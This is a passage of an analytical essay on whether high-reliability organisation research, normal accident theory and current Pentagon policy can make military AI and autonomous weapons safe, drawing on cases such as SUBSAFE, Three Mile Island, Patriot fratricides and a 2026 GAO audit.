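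SUBSAFE and the carriers achieve reliability in nearly opposite ways. Carrier crews improvise and argue, while SUBSAFE leaves shipyard workers very little discretion. This is probably because a welder has time to follow a written procedure and a sailor watching a jet drift off course does not. A military using AI would need both approaches, with strict record-keeping for the people who build and update a model and freedom for its operators to stop it.

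### Cases chosen because they succeeded

One objection is that the Berkeley group picked organisations that were already doing well. Without less reliable organisations for comparison, its research cannot show whether the practices they shared made them reliable. Roberts concedes that most research in the field still selects its cases this way. The group also studied parts of organisations, so a finding about a flight deck may not apply to the whole ship. Despite its good landing record, the *Enterprise* ran aground on a rock off San Diego in the same period, and Rochlin and colleagues suspected that an overloaded training exercise had contributed.

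The researchers also knew little about how the practices they saw had developed. Roberts retells an army story, probably untrue, about a gun crew in which one man always stood to the side with his fist clenched and his arm out. Nobody could explain this until a veteran of the First World War recognised the stance of the man who used to hold the horses. Some of the practices the researchers recorded on carriers may have had as little to do with safety.

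The researchers claimed less than many of their followers do. They called their carrier conclusions preliminary. Bourrier writes that they chose their cases deliberately and never meant to test a large sample. Rochlin later wrote that "making things work better was not the reason for our being there", and he thought "reliability-seeking" would have been a better label, since "high reliability" suggests that an organisation has met some fixed standard. Their work shows that a military can do very hazardous work for years with few disasters, but not that another organisation would get the same result by copying the habits. The SUBSAFE evidence is less open to this objection because it compares the same navy before and after the programme began, though the comparison was not an experiment.

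Perrow and the political scientist Scott Sagan have argued that even good organisations cannot escape some accidents. The engineers Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) raise a different problem in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*. They say that the group's cases were mostly not tightly coupled, meaning that faults spread slowly enough for someone to stop them. Air traffic controllers keep aircraft far enough apart to leave time for correcting a mistake, and a carrier in peacetime can delay a landing or send the aircraft elsewhere. On this view, much of the reliability that the researchers credited to culture came from slack in the design. Engineers can build slack into a new system too, but only where the job allows a delay.

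### Aegis crews and Dietterich's three lessons

Crews of Aegis warships can set the air defence system to engage threats automatically. After the *Vincennes* disaster, the Navy overhauled how it trained these crews and adopted many high-reliability practices, according to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), as summarised by the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich in AIhub's *Robust human organizations* (2019). Scharre suggests that an autonomous weapon is safe only in the hands of a high-reliability organisation.

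The overhaul shows that a navy can learn from a disaster, though how much safer the ships became is harder to say. In December 2024 another Aegis cruiser, USS *Gettysburg*, mistakenly shot down an American fighter over the Red Sea, though both of its crew survived. The mistake shows that crews trained under the new system can still shoot down friendly aircraft. One mistake does not prove that the training failed, because American warships had by then been shooting down drones and missiles in the area for more than a year.

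Dietterich draws three lessons for AI. The first is to design the people and the machine together as one high-reliability team. The software should watch for anomalies in its own behaviour, its surroundings and the crew, and it should combine several different models so that one model's error does not decide the outcome. People must also be able to predict what the software will do.

His second lesson is not to use AI where the people around it cannot work reliably. Police in South Wales used face recognition at 15 public events and caught 234 people wanted on warrants, but also got 2,451 false alarms. Dietterich thinks a police force could manage that many errors if staff checked every match carefully, but an officer with a body camera, facing someone who may be armed, could not. The same test would rule out some military uses of software that might be acceptable at a headquarters. An analyst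 with an hour can look for other evidence about a suggested target, while a gun crew with ten seconds can do little more than accept or refuse the suggestion.

Dietterich also wants AI to monitor the organisation for signs of overconfidence or fatigue and to have the power to halt operations, as any sailor on a flight deck does. That power suits some jobs much better than others. A mistaken halt on a carrier usually delays work by a few minutes, but one during a missile attack could lead to the ship being sunk, and an enemy who learned what triggered a halt could use it to switch off the defences. Dietterich does not report a trial of any of these proposals.

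### Whether the conditions hold for AI

The successes on carriers and submarines depended on at least five conditions, and military AI meets them unevenly.

Carrier crews adapted to jets, angled decks and radar-controlled landings, but they had years to relearn their jobs, and the Navy changed a proven method only after some unit had shown an improvement at sea. Sailors in the 1980s still logged data from advanced radars with grease pencils. One carrier tried to introduce a computer system called ZOG, but it would have worked as intended only if someone had entered almost everything there was to know about running the ship. A language model trained on the ship's documents would also lack most of that knowledge, because crews had never written it down.

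AI models change much faster than carrier equipment did. A military could freeze one version and learn its faults, but in combat a frozen model falls behind an enemy who keeps changing tactics. AI models are also harder to certify. Inspectors can use ultrasound to check whether a particular pipe joint is sound. Records of a model's training and tests show what its developers did, but they give much less assurance about how the model will behave in untested situations.

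Carrier crews got quick feedback on their work. On a busy day, a crew might set the arresting engines 600 to 1,000 times, and it found out within seconds if a setting was badly wrong. Units that use targeting software rarely get feedback like that. After an air strike, the unit that recommended the target may never learn who was in the building. If it wrongly records the strike as a success, the error can enter the data for the next model.

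Reliable work of this kind takes money and spare people. The dozen people listening to one voice network on a carrier can catch mistakes, but they look wasteful when there are none to catch. SUBSAFE needs auditors, engineers and decades of records, and in 2003 Rear Admiral Sullivan was already worried that staff cuts would weaken it. Armed forces often adopt AI to do the same work with fewer people, which removes the kind of spare attention that caught errors on the carriers. A force could use some of the saved time for checking, but it would have to choose to do so and keep to that choice in a war, when it is short of people.

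**SUBSAFE protects safety from rival goals.** Its safety office is not responsible for delivering a submarine on time, and it can refuse to certify one even if it is late. The Pentagon's senior review of autonomous weapons is a similar safeguard, but the Pentagon can waive it. SUBSAFE also allows exceptions, but a technical authority must judge the risk and answer for the decision. Submariners have a personal reason to insist on the rules, and so do the many designers and senior managers who go along on sea trials. The developers of a targeting model, by contrast, are rarely near the people it might misidentify.

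Combat puts more pressure on this condition than on any other. The Berkeley researchers, who studied carriers in peacetime, wrote that the balance between safety and effectiveness shifts in war because some risks become necessary. They also described the Navy as a "can-do" organisation that is reluctant to admit it is unready until well after the situation has become dangerous.

Roberts stresses that all the organisations in the original study took many years to become so reliable. When the Soviet Union was fitting out a large carrier in the 1980s, Rochlin and colleagues predicted that its navy would need several training cycles of two or three years each to approach Western performance, and that sailors would probably die in the process. SUBSAFE is a more hopeful precedent, since the US Navy issued the programme's first certification rules within nine months of the *Thresher* disaster. But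 the Navy had been operating submarines for more than half a century by then, and it still changed the rules 37 times in the next 11 years.

Another advantage of SUBSAFE as a model for AI is that it covers contractors from the design stage onward. High-reliability research mostly examines what a military does with equipment after receiving it. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding points out in *Machine Failing* (2024) that this research leaves out the contractors who write the software. An AI equivalent would have to bind the companies that train the models, and the military would need the right to inspect their work and refuse updates.

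## The case that accidents happen whatever the culture

Charles Perrow thought that some technologies would have serious accidents however well people ran them. He developed the idea after the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and published it in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*. He called these accidents "normal" because they follow from the system's design, not because they happen often.

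Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, retells the accident. Moisture from a leaking seal got into an unrelated system, which shut off two pumps that cooled the reactor. Emergency pumps started, but somebody had left a valve closed, so their water could not get through. A repair tag hid the light that would have warned the operators. The nuclear reaction stopped automatically, but the core was still hot, and as the pressure rose a relief valve opened and stuck open. The light for that valve failed. All this began within 13 seconds. The operators, facing some 2,000 alarms, took eight minutes to find the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to find the open one. Nobody died, but the clean-up cost about $1 billion.

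Perrow traced such accidents to the combination of interactive complexity and tight coupling. In an interactively complex system, parts affect one another in ways the designers did not plan and the operators cannot see, as when the leaking seal stopped the pumps. In a tightly coupled system, one step follows another so fast that a fault spreads before anyone can stop it. A university is complex, but a problem in one department can usually wait a few days. Engineers understand fairly well how a dam might fail, although it is tightly coupled.

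Each property requires a different kind of management. When parts interact unexpectedly, the people nearest the equipment need freedom to investigate and improvise, because no rule from headquarters covers what they are seeing. When faults spread fast, nobody has time to improvise, and one person's experiment can wreck someone else's part of the system, so headquarters has to choose the responses in advance and enforce them. An organisation whose system has both properties cannot fully meet both needs, and *Machine Failing* gives this conflict as the reason the theory treats accidents as unavoidable.

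Carrier crews seem to manage the conflict by following rank in routine work and expertise in an emergency. But a crew can switch only after someone notices the emergency and works out who the expert is. A jet sliding toward the edge of a deck is easy to notice. At Three Mile Island, the operators knew within seconds that something was wrong, but for more than two hours they did not know what it was.

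Perrow accepted that better organisation prevents many accidents. He also thought people could make some systems safer by redesigning them, and he cited air traffic control, where they had reduced both complexity and coupling. But if a system was both complex and tightly coupled and could kill many people, he saw only three choices: accept the risk, shut the system down or redesign it radically.

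### What Sagan added

Perrow's theory was mainly about technology. Sagan's *The limits of safety* (1993) extended it to the behaviour of the organisations in charge, using Cold War nuclear cases that ranged from the Cuban Missile Crisis to a 1968 bomber crash in Greenland. *High reliability organizations* (2019) quotes his fair summary of the opposing view, that a well-designed organisation can make up for the known weaknesses of the people in it. American nuclear forces should have been a good example of this, since they had money, discipline and an obvious reason to be careful.

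Sagan argued that backups can themselves cause accidents, which he jokingly calls "the problem of redundancy problem" in The American Scholar's *On the Brink*. Every safety device adds parts that can fail or interact with other parts, and can hide the state of the system from its operators. The psychologist James Reason similarly argued that layers of engineered defences in industry have made single failures much less dangerous but have left operators remote from the process they are supposed to control. People may also take more risks when they think a backup will save them.

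He also argued that safety competes with an organisation's other goals. Nuclear commanders had to be able to launch at short notice but also to prevent unauthorised launches, and a lock that helps prevent unauthorised launches can delay an authorised one. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), a paper from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), predicts the same conflict with autonomous weapons. Commanders who want to surprise an enemy may order radio silence, which also stops operators from monitoring a weapon or switching it off. They may also prefer weapons that are hard to predict, because an enemy can exploit predictable behaviour.

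Units that make mistakes often have reasons to conceal them. Sagan found that political manoeuvring and even cover-ups limited what anyone learned from dangerous incidents with nuclear weapons. An aircraft crash leaves wreckage and usually leads to an inquiry, but a sergeant who clears up a false alarm in two minutes may never report it. This is a problem for the hopeful view, which relies on organisations studying their small errors before they have a large one.

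Even an honest organisation can learn only from what it has experienced or can rehearse. Sagan's table comparing the two theories, reproduced by UNIDIR, includes the point that organisations cannot train for operations that are unimagined, extremely dangerous or politically unacceptable. A nuclear war is arguably all three.

Milan's *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons* reproduces a passage in which Sagan wrote that the military had done better than anyone should have expected, and that the problems "reflect the inherent limits of organizational safety". If he is right, replacing careless officers with careful ones would help less than it seems.

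### Why a second sensor helps less than expected

A simple calculation shows how much a backup's value depends on whether it fails independently of the main system. The numbers are illustrative.

Suppose a warning sensor misses one real attack in 1,000. If a second sensor is equally good and fails for entirely separate reasons, both will miss only one attack in 1,000,000 (1/1,000 × 1/1,000). But if 5% of each sensor's misses have a cause that makes both fail, such as the same software fault, both will miss about one attack in 20,000 (5% of 1/1,000). That is 20 times better than a single sensor, but 50 times worse than if the sensors failed independently. Adding a third sensor with the same weakness would barely reduce the number of missed attacks.

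The second sensor also affects false alarms. Suppose the system checks once an hour and each sensor wrongly reports an attack once in every 1,000 checks, again with a 5% overlap. The designers must decide whether either sensor alone can sound the alert or both must report an attack.

| Arrangement | Real attacks missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1 in 1,000 | about 9 a year |
| Two sensors, either can sound the alert | about 1 in 20,000 | about 17 a year |
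| Two sensors, both must agree | about 1 in 500 | about 1 every two years |

Neither way of combining two sensors reduces both false alarms and missed attacks. If either sensor can sound the alert, the crew gets nearly twice as many false alarms as it would with one. Because real attacks are very rare, almost every alarm is false, and the crew may ignore a real one. If both sensors must agree, the system misses attacks about twice as often as a single sensor would.

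It is hard to know in advance what two backups have in common. The Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan had 13 backup generators in 2011. The earthquake that cut its outside power also caused a tsunami, which disabled 12 of the generators. The plant's designers had planned for an earthquake, a flood and a loss of power, but not for a flood that high just after the power had failed.

A person who checks a machine by reading its own screen can also repeat its errors. In the Tornado shootdown of 2003, the Patriot system misidentified the jet as a missile, and the equipment that should have recognised it as friendly failed. The operator had to approve the shot and did so, relying on the system's identification.

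### Applying the theory to autonomous weapons

Scharre, John Borrie, Stephanie Carvin and Matthijs Maas have all applied normal accident theory to autonomous weapons. Their argument does not require machines to make more mistakes than soldiers. Scharre accepts that an autonomous weapon might fail less often than one a person controls, but he worries more about the damage it could do before anyone stopped it.

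He compares weapons that attack enemy radars. The American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes toward a radar its crew has chosen. Israel's Harpy can circle for more than two and a half hours and attack a radar it finds for itself, destroying itself in the attack. A hypothetical autonomous drone with several missiles could keep attacking until it had fired them all. If the same fault made all three mistake friendly radars for hostile ones, the HARM would have little time or space to find the wrong target, the Harpy could hit one, and the drone could hit several.

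Copies of the same software are also likely to share its faults. Suppose 1,000 soldiers each have a one-in-1,000 chance of misjudging a situation. If their errors are independent, one soldier will be wrong on average, and ten being wrong at once is extremely unlikely. If 1,000 identical machines have the same error rate but always fail together, all of them will be wrong in one situation out of 1,000. The average number of errors is the same, but the machines could destroy much of their own side within hours. Real machines would not always fail together, because each would see the battlefield from a different place. Still, a military that replaces many people with one program loses some of the protection it got from people disagreeing.

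Dietterich's proposal, published by AIhub, is to combine several different models to restore that protection. This would work to the extent that the models make different errors, but models trained on the same images of the same vehicles might well make the same ones.

The problem is worse in war than in civil aviation because an enemy will search for a weapon's faults, by breaking into its software, feeding it false data or learning to exploit patterns in its behavior. A fault that would occur once in 10,000 ordinary flights could then occur whenever the enemy wanted. Test results are therefore a poor guide to how often such a fault will appear in combat.

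Fast systems leave people too little time to intervene. Scharre's example is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the American stock market lost nearly 10% of its value within minutes as automated trading programs reacted to one another. Investigators still disagree about the cause, and prosecutors later charged a London trader with manipulating the market. Regulators responded with circuit breakers that halt trading when prices fall too fast. Opposing armies have no regulator to halt them, so each would have to build pauses into its own weapons and accept that the enemy might not do the same.

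A weapon can cause trouble without firing. Scharre credits Borrie, a disarmament researcher, with the point that an autonomous weapon that no longer obeys commands would be like an accidental minefield spread over a wide area, and its own side could not safely go near it.

Maas (2018), in *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'*, adds that AI may give few warnings. When a reactor overheats and recovers, engineers can recognize the near miss and study its cause. Operators of a model whose workings nobody can follow may not know what a near miss looks like, so they could have several without noticing. Maas also warns that monitoring software and automatic tripwires add parts that can fail unnoticed. Dietterich wants AI to watch for its own anomalies, but Maas's warning is a reason to expect that this will cause some new failures as well as prevent others.

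Maas thinks some AI systems are more prone to normal accidents than others. The danger is smaller when people have time to review a decision, or when everyone involved wants the system to be safe, as in medicine. In combat, the enemy wants the opposite, and there may be little time for review. By this reasoning, software that helps plan a supply route over a week is much less worrying than a drone defence system, even if both use the same model.

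The main military evidence in this literature is the Patriot's record. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries fired in 11 engagements, two of which (18%) killed friendly aircrew. But the failure rate was tiny relative to the number of friendly aircraft the batteries could have shot at. There were 60 batteries and coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, so Patriot radars may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. Scharre concludes that even a very rare failure becomes likely when there are that many chances for it to happen.

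The second shootdown fits the theory better than the first. After the Tornado shootdown, the Army kept its Patriots on standby so that they would not fire automatically. On 2 April a battery falsely detected a ballistic missile, probably because of interference between radars. The operator brought the system to "ready" to prepare for an attack. The launcher was in automatic mode, so it fired, and the missile hit an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Investigators never established why the missile headed for that aircraft. The standby order was a sensible precaution, but it also meant that switching to "ready" was in effect an order to fire, even though it looked like preparation.

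The Tornado case is less convincing because the Army had seen the friend-or-foe equipment perform badly in many exercises and had not fixed it. That looks more like neglect than an unforeseeable interaction.

### The 1994 exchange

The two schools argued directly in the *Journal of Contingencies and Crisis Management* in 1994. In his article *The limits of safety*, later reprinted in a collection (Perrow, 2006), Perrow called Sagan's book an "enhancement" of his own theory. La Porte and Rochlin, two of the Berkeley researchers, objected that the critics had turned their fieldwork into a rival theory they had never proposed. They had studied how certain organisations kept failures rare, and had not claimed that good management could rule out accidents. Later they complained that they had become a straw man and that the choice between the two schools was false. Sagan called for a political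 theory of reliability that would take account of the conflicting interests inside an organisation.

La Porte and Rochlin's claims were probably right, but they were also modest, so citing them can support only limited conclusions about military AI.

Perrow's side has a different weakness. Its theory is hard to refute, because any clean record is compatible with the claim that an accident will happen eventually. The theory also leaves out how soon to expect an accident, which is what a military most needs to know. A system with a 1% chance of disaster each year and a system with a 0.01% chance will both fail eventually, but the average wait is 100 years for one and 10,000 for the other.

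Scholars also disagree about which accidents count as normal accidents. In The Montreal Review's *Normal Accidents Living with High Risk Technologies*, Perrow says that a normal accident happens when everyone is trying very hard to be safe, and that Chernobyl and Fukushima therefore do not count. Scharre, however, uses Fukushima as one of his main examples. Andrew Hopkins, in *The limits of normal accident theory*, argues that the theory's concepts are too vague to determine which accidents it covers, and that it covers very few. He also thinks that adding group interests and power, as Sagan did, replaces the theory instead of extending it.

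The loss of the submarine *Thresher* shows how the definition of a normal accident can make the theory hard to refute. The chain of failures that the Navy thinks sank her looks like a textbook normal accident, and the record since SUBSAFE looks like evidence that an organisation can prevent such accidents. But the shipyard had put its schedule ahead of testing the pipe joints, so a defender of the theory could reply that not everyone was trying very hard and that the loss was therefore never a normal accident.

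### What would count against each side

To test Perrow's theory fairly, analysts would have to rate systems for complexity and coupling before looking at the accident records. Two results would count against the theory. One is that the systems rated complex and tightly coupled had no more serious accidents, for the same amount of use, than the rest. The other is that better training and reporting, without changes to the equipment, lowered their accident rate to that of simpler systems. SUBSAFE cannot settle this, because it changed the design and materials of submarines as well as the habits of the people who built them.

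The high-reliability view would be weaker if accidents were as common in organisations that outsiders had rated highly for training, error reporting and freedom to halt work as in poorly rated ones using the same equipment. It would also be weaker if investigators found that most accidents came from interactions nobody had noticed and few from ignored warnings, the kind of failure a better culture could fix.

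Near misses are harder to use as evidence. According to the podcast Talking About Organizations, Perrow called an event an accident only if it left the system permanently unusable. If a shutdown or some other remedy saved the system, he called it an incident. People who trust safeguards can treat an incident as proof that they worked, while people who think accidents are inevitable can treat it as an accident that happened to stop early. To decide between these readings, investigators would have to determine whether a planned safeguard stopped the event and would probably work again.

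A military could run part of this test on AI without waiting for a disaster. It could have outsiders rate the safety practices of many units, give those units the same drone defence with the same version of the software, and then compare their results. The comparison should use something outsiders can check, such as how often each unit's guns lock on to friendly aircraft, as recorded in automatic logs. The number of errors each unit reports would be a worse measure, because a unit that reports honestly would look worse than one that hides its mistakes.

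## The case that competition, secrecy and shifted costs wear caution down

Perrow and the Berkeley researchers disagreed about how safe an organisation can be when its people try hard to make it safe. Sullivan doubts that armed forces adopting AI have enough reason to keep trying. Sullivan is responding to the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who call AI a "normal technology". They expect it to spread slowly, as electricity did, because institutions avoid risk and struggle to fit new tools into old routines. But they regard military AI as an exception that needs its own analysis, which Sullivan tries to provide.

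### Who pays for a mistake

Commanders have different incentives from doctors, whom patients can sue for relying on an untested program, and from executives, whom shareholders can punish for wasting money on one. A small gain in speed or precision can decide a battle, and nobody knows exactly what the enemy's software can do, so planners assume the worst and try to field their own software early. Sullivan adds that American procurement rules offer ways to avoid delay, including classified purchases and authorisations for "urgent needs".

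He also argues that the military makes others bear the consequences of its errors. His financial example is a set of contracts from mid-2025, worth up to $200 million each, with Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. In his view, paying for four competing products shows a tolerance for loss that no business would have. But buying from several suppliers is also an ordinary way to avoid depending on one. He is more persuasive about the people near a target, who did not choose the software and can rarely hold anyone to account for its mistakes.

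Secrecy is the last part of his argument. If a chatbot invents a legal precedent, the judge notices, but military analysts seldom get such a correction after an air strike. Those who expected to find fighters tend to conclude that they found them, and institutions reward reports of success. Independent researchers cannot check the data because it is classified, and the government can invoke the state secrets privilege to keep evidence out of court.

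The argument that caution weakens when other people bear the harm applies to some kinds of mistakes much better than others. A service that shoots down its own jet loses the aircraft and perhaps the crew, and other pilots will demand an explanation, but a unit that bombs the wrong house may never find out. If shifting harm onto others were the main problem, caution should disappear first from work that protects civilians and last from work that protects a force's own members. The American record of 2025 and 2026 only partly fits that prediction.

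### Being ahead and being safe

Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the US Navy, had made a broader argument about competition in *Technology Roulette* (2018), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. He accepted that the United States had good reasons to want better technology than its rivals, but denied that superiority is the same as security. A force strong enough to deter an attack can still have accidents. Danzig expected accidents, sabotage and unplanned effects because new military technologies are complex and hard to understand, and they interact with one another.

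Danzig also pointed out that when one country shows that a weapon works, others copy it, and some of them spend less on safety. A country that develops a weapon first can therefore increase its own exposure to accidents, even if its own systems are well made. He thought keeping a human in the loop would help little, and even less as systems became faster and more complex. He wanted governments to weigh the risk of losing control when they choose technologies, and to work with allies and adversaries to plan for accidents.

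One country's caution can limit only its own share of the risk. As an illustration, suppose five militaries each have a 1% chance a year of an AI accident serious enough to harm other countries. The chance of at least one such accident is about 4.9% a year. If one of the five halves its own risk, that chance falls only to about 4.4%.

Danzig conceded that nobody could reliably estimate the real probabilities, which makes his warning hard to use in a decision about a particular weapon. An official can agree with all of it and still not know whether a given drone needs another six months of trials. The warning is more useful as an objection to the assumption that whoever fields a technology first will be safer as a result.

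### How safe is safe enough

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West argue that talk of a race has already changed the standard a military system has to meet. Both work at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry. They start from the risk threshold, the level of risk above which somebody must act. Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who had worked on the atomic bomb, helped develop formal risk analysis during the Cold War. He thought engineers should measure a risk and the public, through its institutions, should decide whether to accept it. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper limit of about one death a year for every 10,000 people.

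Khlaaf and West note that American engineers developed strict nuclear safety methods during an arms race with the Soviet Union, while today's developers cite a race with China as a reason to relax them.

Safety integrity levels are an example of a proper threshold. Engineers use them to state how often a protective system may fail when needed. The lowest level allows failure in 1% to 10% of cases, and the highest in no more than 0.01%. Engineers then write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system meets its target for a particular use in a particular setting. An aviation regulator, for instance, certifies a specific aircraft design against specific requirements, not "flying vehicles" in general.

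Khlaaf and West say that general tests of a language model cannot do this job. A commander can learn little from a high score on puzzles about how often the model will mistake an ambulance for a missile launcher. They accuse AI companies of "safety revisionism", by which they mean keeping terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" but loosening their meanings. An officer who hears these terms may assume that somebody has done the work they originally described. Khlaaf and West add that two kinds of secrecy now overlap, since companies do not disclose how they built a model and the military does not disclose how it uses one.

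Their argument about vocabulary is strong. Their evidence that thresholds have fallen in weapons programmes is weaker, because most of it comes from company frameworks and policy statements. They cite Task Force Lima, a Pentagon group set up to work out how to evaluate these models, which ended with the creation of a unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation". This suggests what officials prioritise, but it does not establish that anyone fielded a system with a higher permitted failure rate than its predecessor.

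Khlaaf and West also reject average human performance as a benchmark because machines fail in different and less predictable ways. They are right that an average can hide a fault shared by every copy of a program. But a commander who rejects a targeting program will usually ask tired analysts to do the same work, and their error rate matters to the people being bombed. The comparison is useful if it includes the worst failures as well as the typical ones.

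### Competition without an arms race

In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Scharre rejects the phrase "arms race" for AI. He uses the political scientist Michael Wallace's definition, which requires rivals' military spending to grow abnormally fast, at more than 10% a year and sometimes 20% to 25%, against a historical norm of 4% to 5%. One estimate put American military research on AI at $5 billion in fiscal year 2020, or about 0.7% of the defence budget. AI is also a general-purpose technology like electricity, so much of the competition isn't about weapons.

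The figure is now old. The Pentagon asked for $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in its 2026 budget request, still only a little more than 1% of the total. The two figures cover different categories, so comparing them doesn't give a meaningful growth rate.

Scharre worries that officials who believe they are in a race will field systems before they have finished testing them, and that rivals will do the same. He calls this a "race to the bottom" on safety. He also worries that each side will automate more of its operations to keep up with the other, until the fighting moves too fast for people to control. He does not use spending to judge caution, and it is a poor guide because a military can cut a test without spending anything.

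He grants that armed forces want reliable equipment but says they also accept accidents as part of the job. Between 2006 and 2020, more than 5,000 American service members died in accidents outside war, nearly a third of all deaths in the force.

His most telling example is the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like an aeroplane. A rotor that descends too fast can sink into its own disturbed air and lose lift. The programme planned 103 tests of this problem but ran only 33, because of what government auditors called "schedule pressures". In April 2000 an Osprey lost lift in this way and crashed, killing 19 service members. The programme's manager said that meeting a funding deadline had mattered more than completing the tests.

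The Osprey counts against the hopeful view, because the military had every reason to want a safe aircraft and cut the tests anyway. But it also fits Sullivan's account poorly, since the people who died were the military's own and the pressure came from a budget deadline, with no rival about to field a similar aircraft. If ordinary deadlines can lead the military to cut tests, an agreement with China to slow down would remove only some of the pressure.

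Scharre concludes that a slow bureaucracy can still rush the step that matters. The F-35 fighter took about 25 years to get from concept to operational use, yet it went into production before its first test flight.

Submarines are the best evidence that competition need not erode caution. The US Navy created SUBSAFE less than a year after the Cuban Missile Crisis and kept it through the rest of the Cold War. Scharre notes that Soviet and Russian submarines have had a much higher accident rate than American ones. The two navies were competing with each other, so rivalry alone cannot explain the difference. Leaders can apparently protect a safety programme from competition, at least when they can cite a recent disaster.

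### The strategy of January 2026

The Pentagon's AI strategy, issued on January 9, is unusually open about putting speed first (Department of War, 2026). The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, writes in it that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

He does not define alignment. In AI research the word usually means that a system does what its makers intend, and in that sense he is accepting some risk that it will not. He might instead mean agreement among offices, since he used almost the same sentence in a speech at SpaceX in which he also complained of "staffing and committee cycles measured in months and years". Either way, he gives no number for the risk he is prepared to accept. Starr thought a democracy should decide openly how much risk to take.

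Some of the orders in the memo are more specific:

- The Pentagon's AI office must arrange to deploy the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release.
- A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" may waive requirements that are not in statute.
- Officials will review the funding of exercises that do not make meaningful use of AI.
- The AI office must report how fast the main projects deploy their systems, and devise measures of how much people use AI and what effect it has on missions.

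The memo's unclassified text does not require anyone to count accidents, wrong recommendations or near misses. Programme managers tend to work toward the numbers their superiors ask for, so this omission may matter more than the sentence about alignment. The memo's classified annex could contain such a requirement.

Hegseth also orders his staff to eliminate "blockers" to several activities, including test and evaluation. The list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests that he sees testing as one of the obstacles, though he could also mean removing whatever slows testers down, which would be welcome.

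The 30-day target leaves little time to find rare faults. Ruling out an error rate above one in 10,000 takes 30,000 clean trials, or 1,000 a day for a month. A computer can easily put that many questions to a language model, but no unit can stage that many realistic engagements. Thirty days is therefore reasonable for a program that drafts travel orders and much less so for one that recommends targets. Hegseth defends the target by arguing that newer models are smarter and more robust, and that troops shouldn't be using ones that are months or years old. He may be right about the average model, but frequent replacement also means operators have to keep relearning how their model behaves.

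Federal law established the Pentagon's independent testing office and requires realistic trials before a major weapon goes into full production. Much of the caution specific to AI has no such legal protection, because Directive 3000.09 and the guidelines on responsible AI are departmental policy.

The strategy can also be read more favourably, as a plan to learn by doing. Hegseth wants small teams to try AI in the field, gather complaints within days and fix what does not work, and he writes of failures that speed up learning. Carrier crews learned this way too, but any sailor could stop the work without fear of punishment. The memo gives no similar protection to someone who wants to stop an AI project.

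### Testers and overseers

In May 2025 Hegseth had already ordered the independent testing office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, about half its previous size, and described some of its functions as redundant. The services kept their own test agencies and run most trials themselves. The office checks their plans and reports the results to Congress, so the cut mainly weakened its ability to challenge tests that were too easy.

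The reduced assessment of risks to civilians that the Brennan Center describes fits the idea that caution disappears where mistakes harm other people. The cut to the testing office does not fit that idea, because soldiers depend on the office to find faults in the weapons they will use. A general preference for speed and smaller staffs explains both cuts better. The cuts are also harder to attribute to rivalry with China in particular, since Hegseth was cutting headquarters staff in areas unrelated to AI.

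For its report *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) asked officials from ten parts of the Pentagon about one AI project each. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* describes systems that identify targets, process surveillance and improve tactical decisions. The auditors asked how far each project followed six tenets from a 2021 memo, which include oversight, verification and real-time monitoring.

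Most of the officials had taken "at least initial steps" to follow the tenets, and some of the projects were still at an early stage. But four said their project's requirements did not align with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. Six had identified risks in using the system in operations, which could be a good sign, because a careful team looks for risks.

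GAO selected the ten projects, which are a small part of the 378 uses of AI that the department had counted by February 2026. Even in a random sample of ten, four positive answers would be consistent with a true share between about 12% and 74%. The officials were also describing their own work. The survey covers a single point in time, so it cannot show whether practice was improving or getting worse. It is fair evidence that project teams neither ignore the guidelines nor reliably follow them.

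The tenets have limited force. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told reporters that they came from a memo, not a department instruction, although people building these systems understood them to be important. The responsible-AI office that helps teams apply them is understaffed, and officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill its vacancies during a reorganisation. According to Military Times, the coordinating council still has no charter setting out its duties or how often it must meet. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* reports that the auditors worry that if the council lapsed again, nobody would settle differing interpretations of the guidance. The Pentagon agreed to address both problems but had not done so by October 22, only eight days after the report came out.

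Who the office reports to may matter as much as its size. GAO reports that the responsible-AI division was supposed to assess systems rigorously while also speeding up adoption and streamlining rules. Its parent office answered to the deputy secretary until August 2025 and now answers to the under secretary for research and engineering, whom Hegseth has also put in charge of the Barrier Removal Board. In SUBSAFE, by contrast, the Navy kept the people who certify a submarine separate from the people who have to deliver it on time.

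Other officials have been adding safeguards. The September 2026 software rules, which require a human check on AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions, came eight months after Hegseth told the department to remove blockers. The rules are binding, whereas the tenets are only guidelines. But the rules cover code that AI writes, not the recommendations a model makes to a targeting officer. They also fit Sullivan's argument about cost fairly well, since faulty code in an aircraft or ship endangers the military's own people first.

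None of this evidence measures harm. Nobody has published accident rates for military AI before and after these changes, so it remains a prediction that a smaller office will lead to more mistaken shots. Secrecy makes that prediction hard to test, as Sullivan warned, although GAO's report shows that Congress can still get access for auditors.

### When delay costs lives

A serious argument for Hegseth's position is that delay can also kill people. In February 2005 Marine commanders in Iraq urgently requested about 1,200 vehicles built to withstand mines. The Pentagon did not make such vehicles its top purchasing priority until May 2007, and roadside bombs killed hundreds of Americans in the meantime. Better vehicles would have saved some of them. Deaths from delay are easy to overlook because no board investigates when a weapon fails to arrive.

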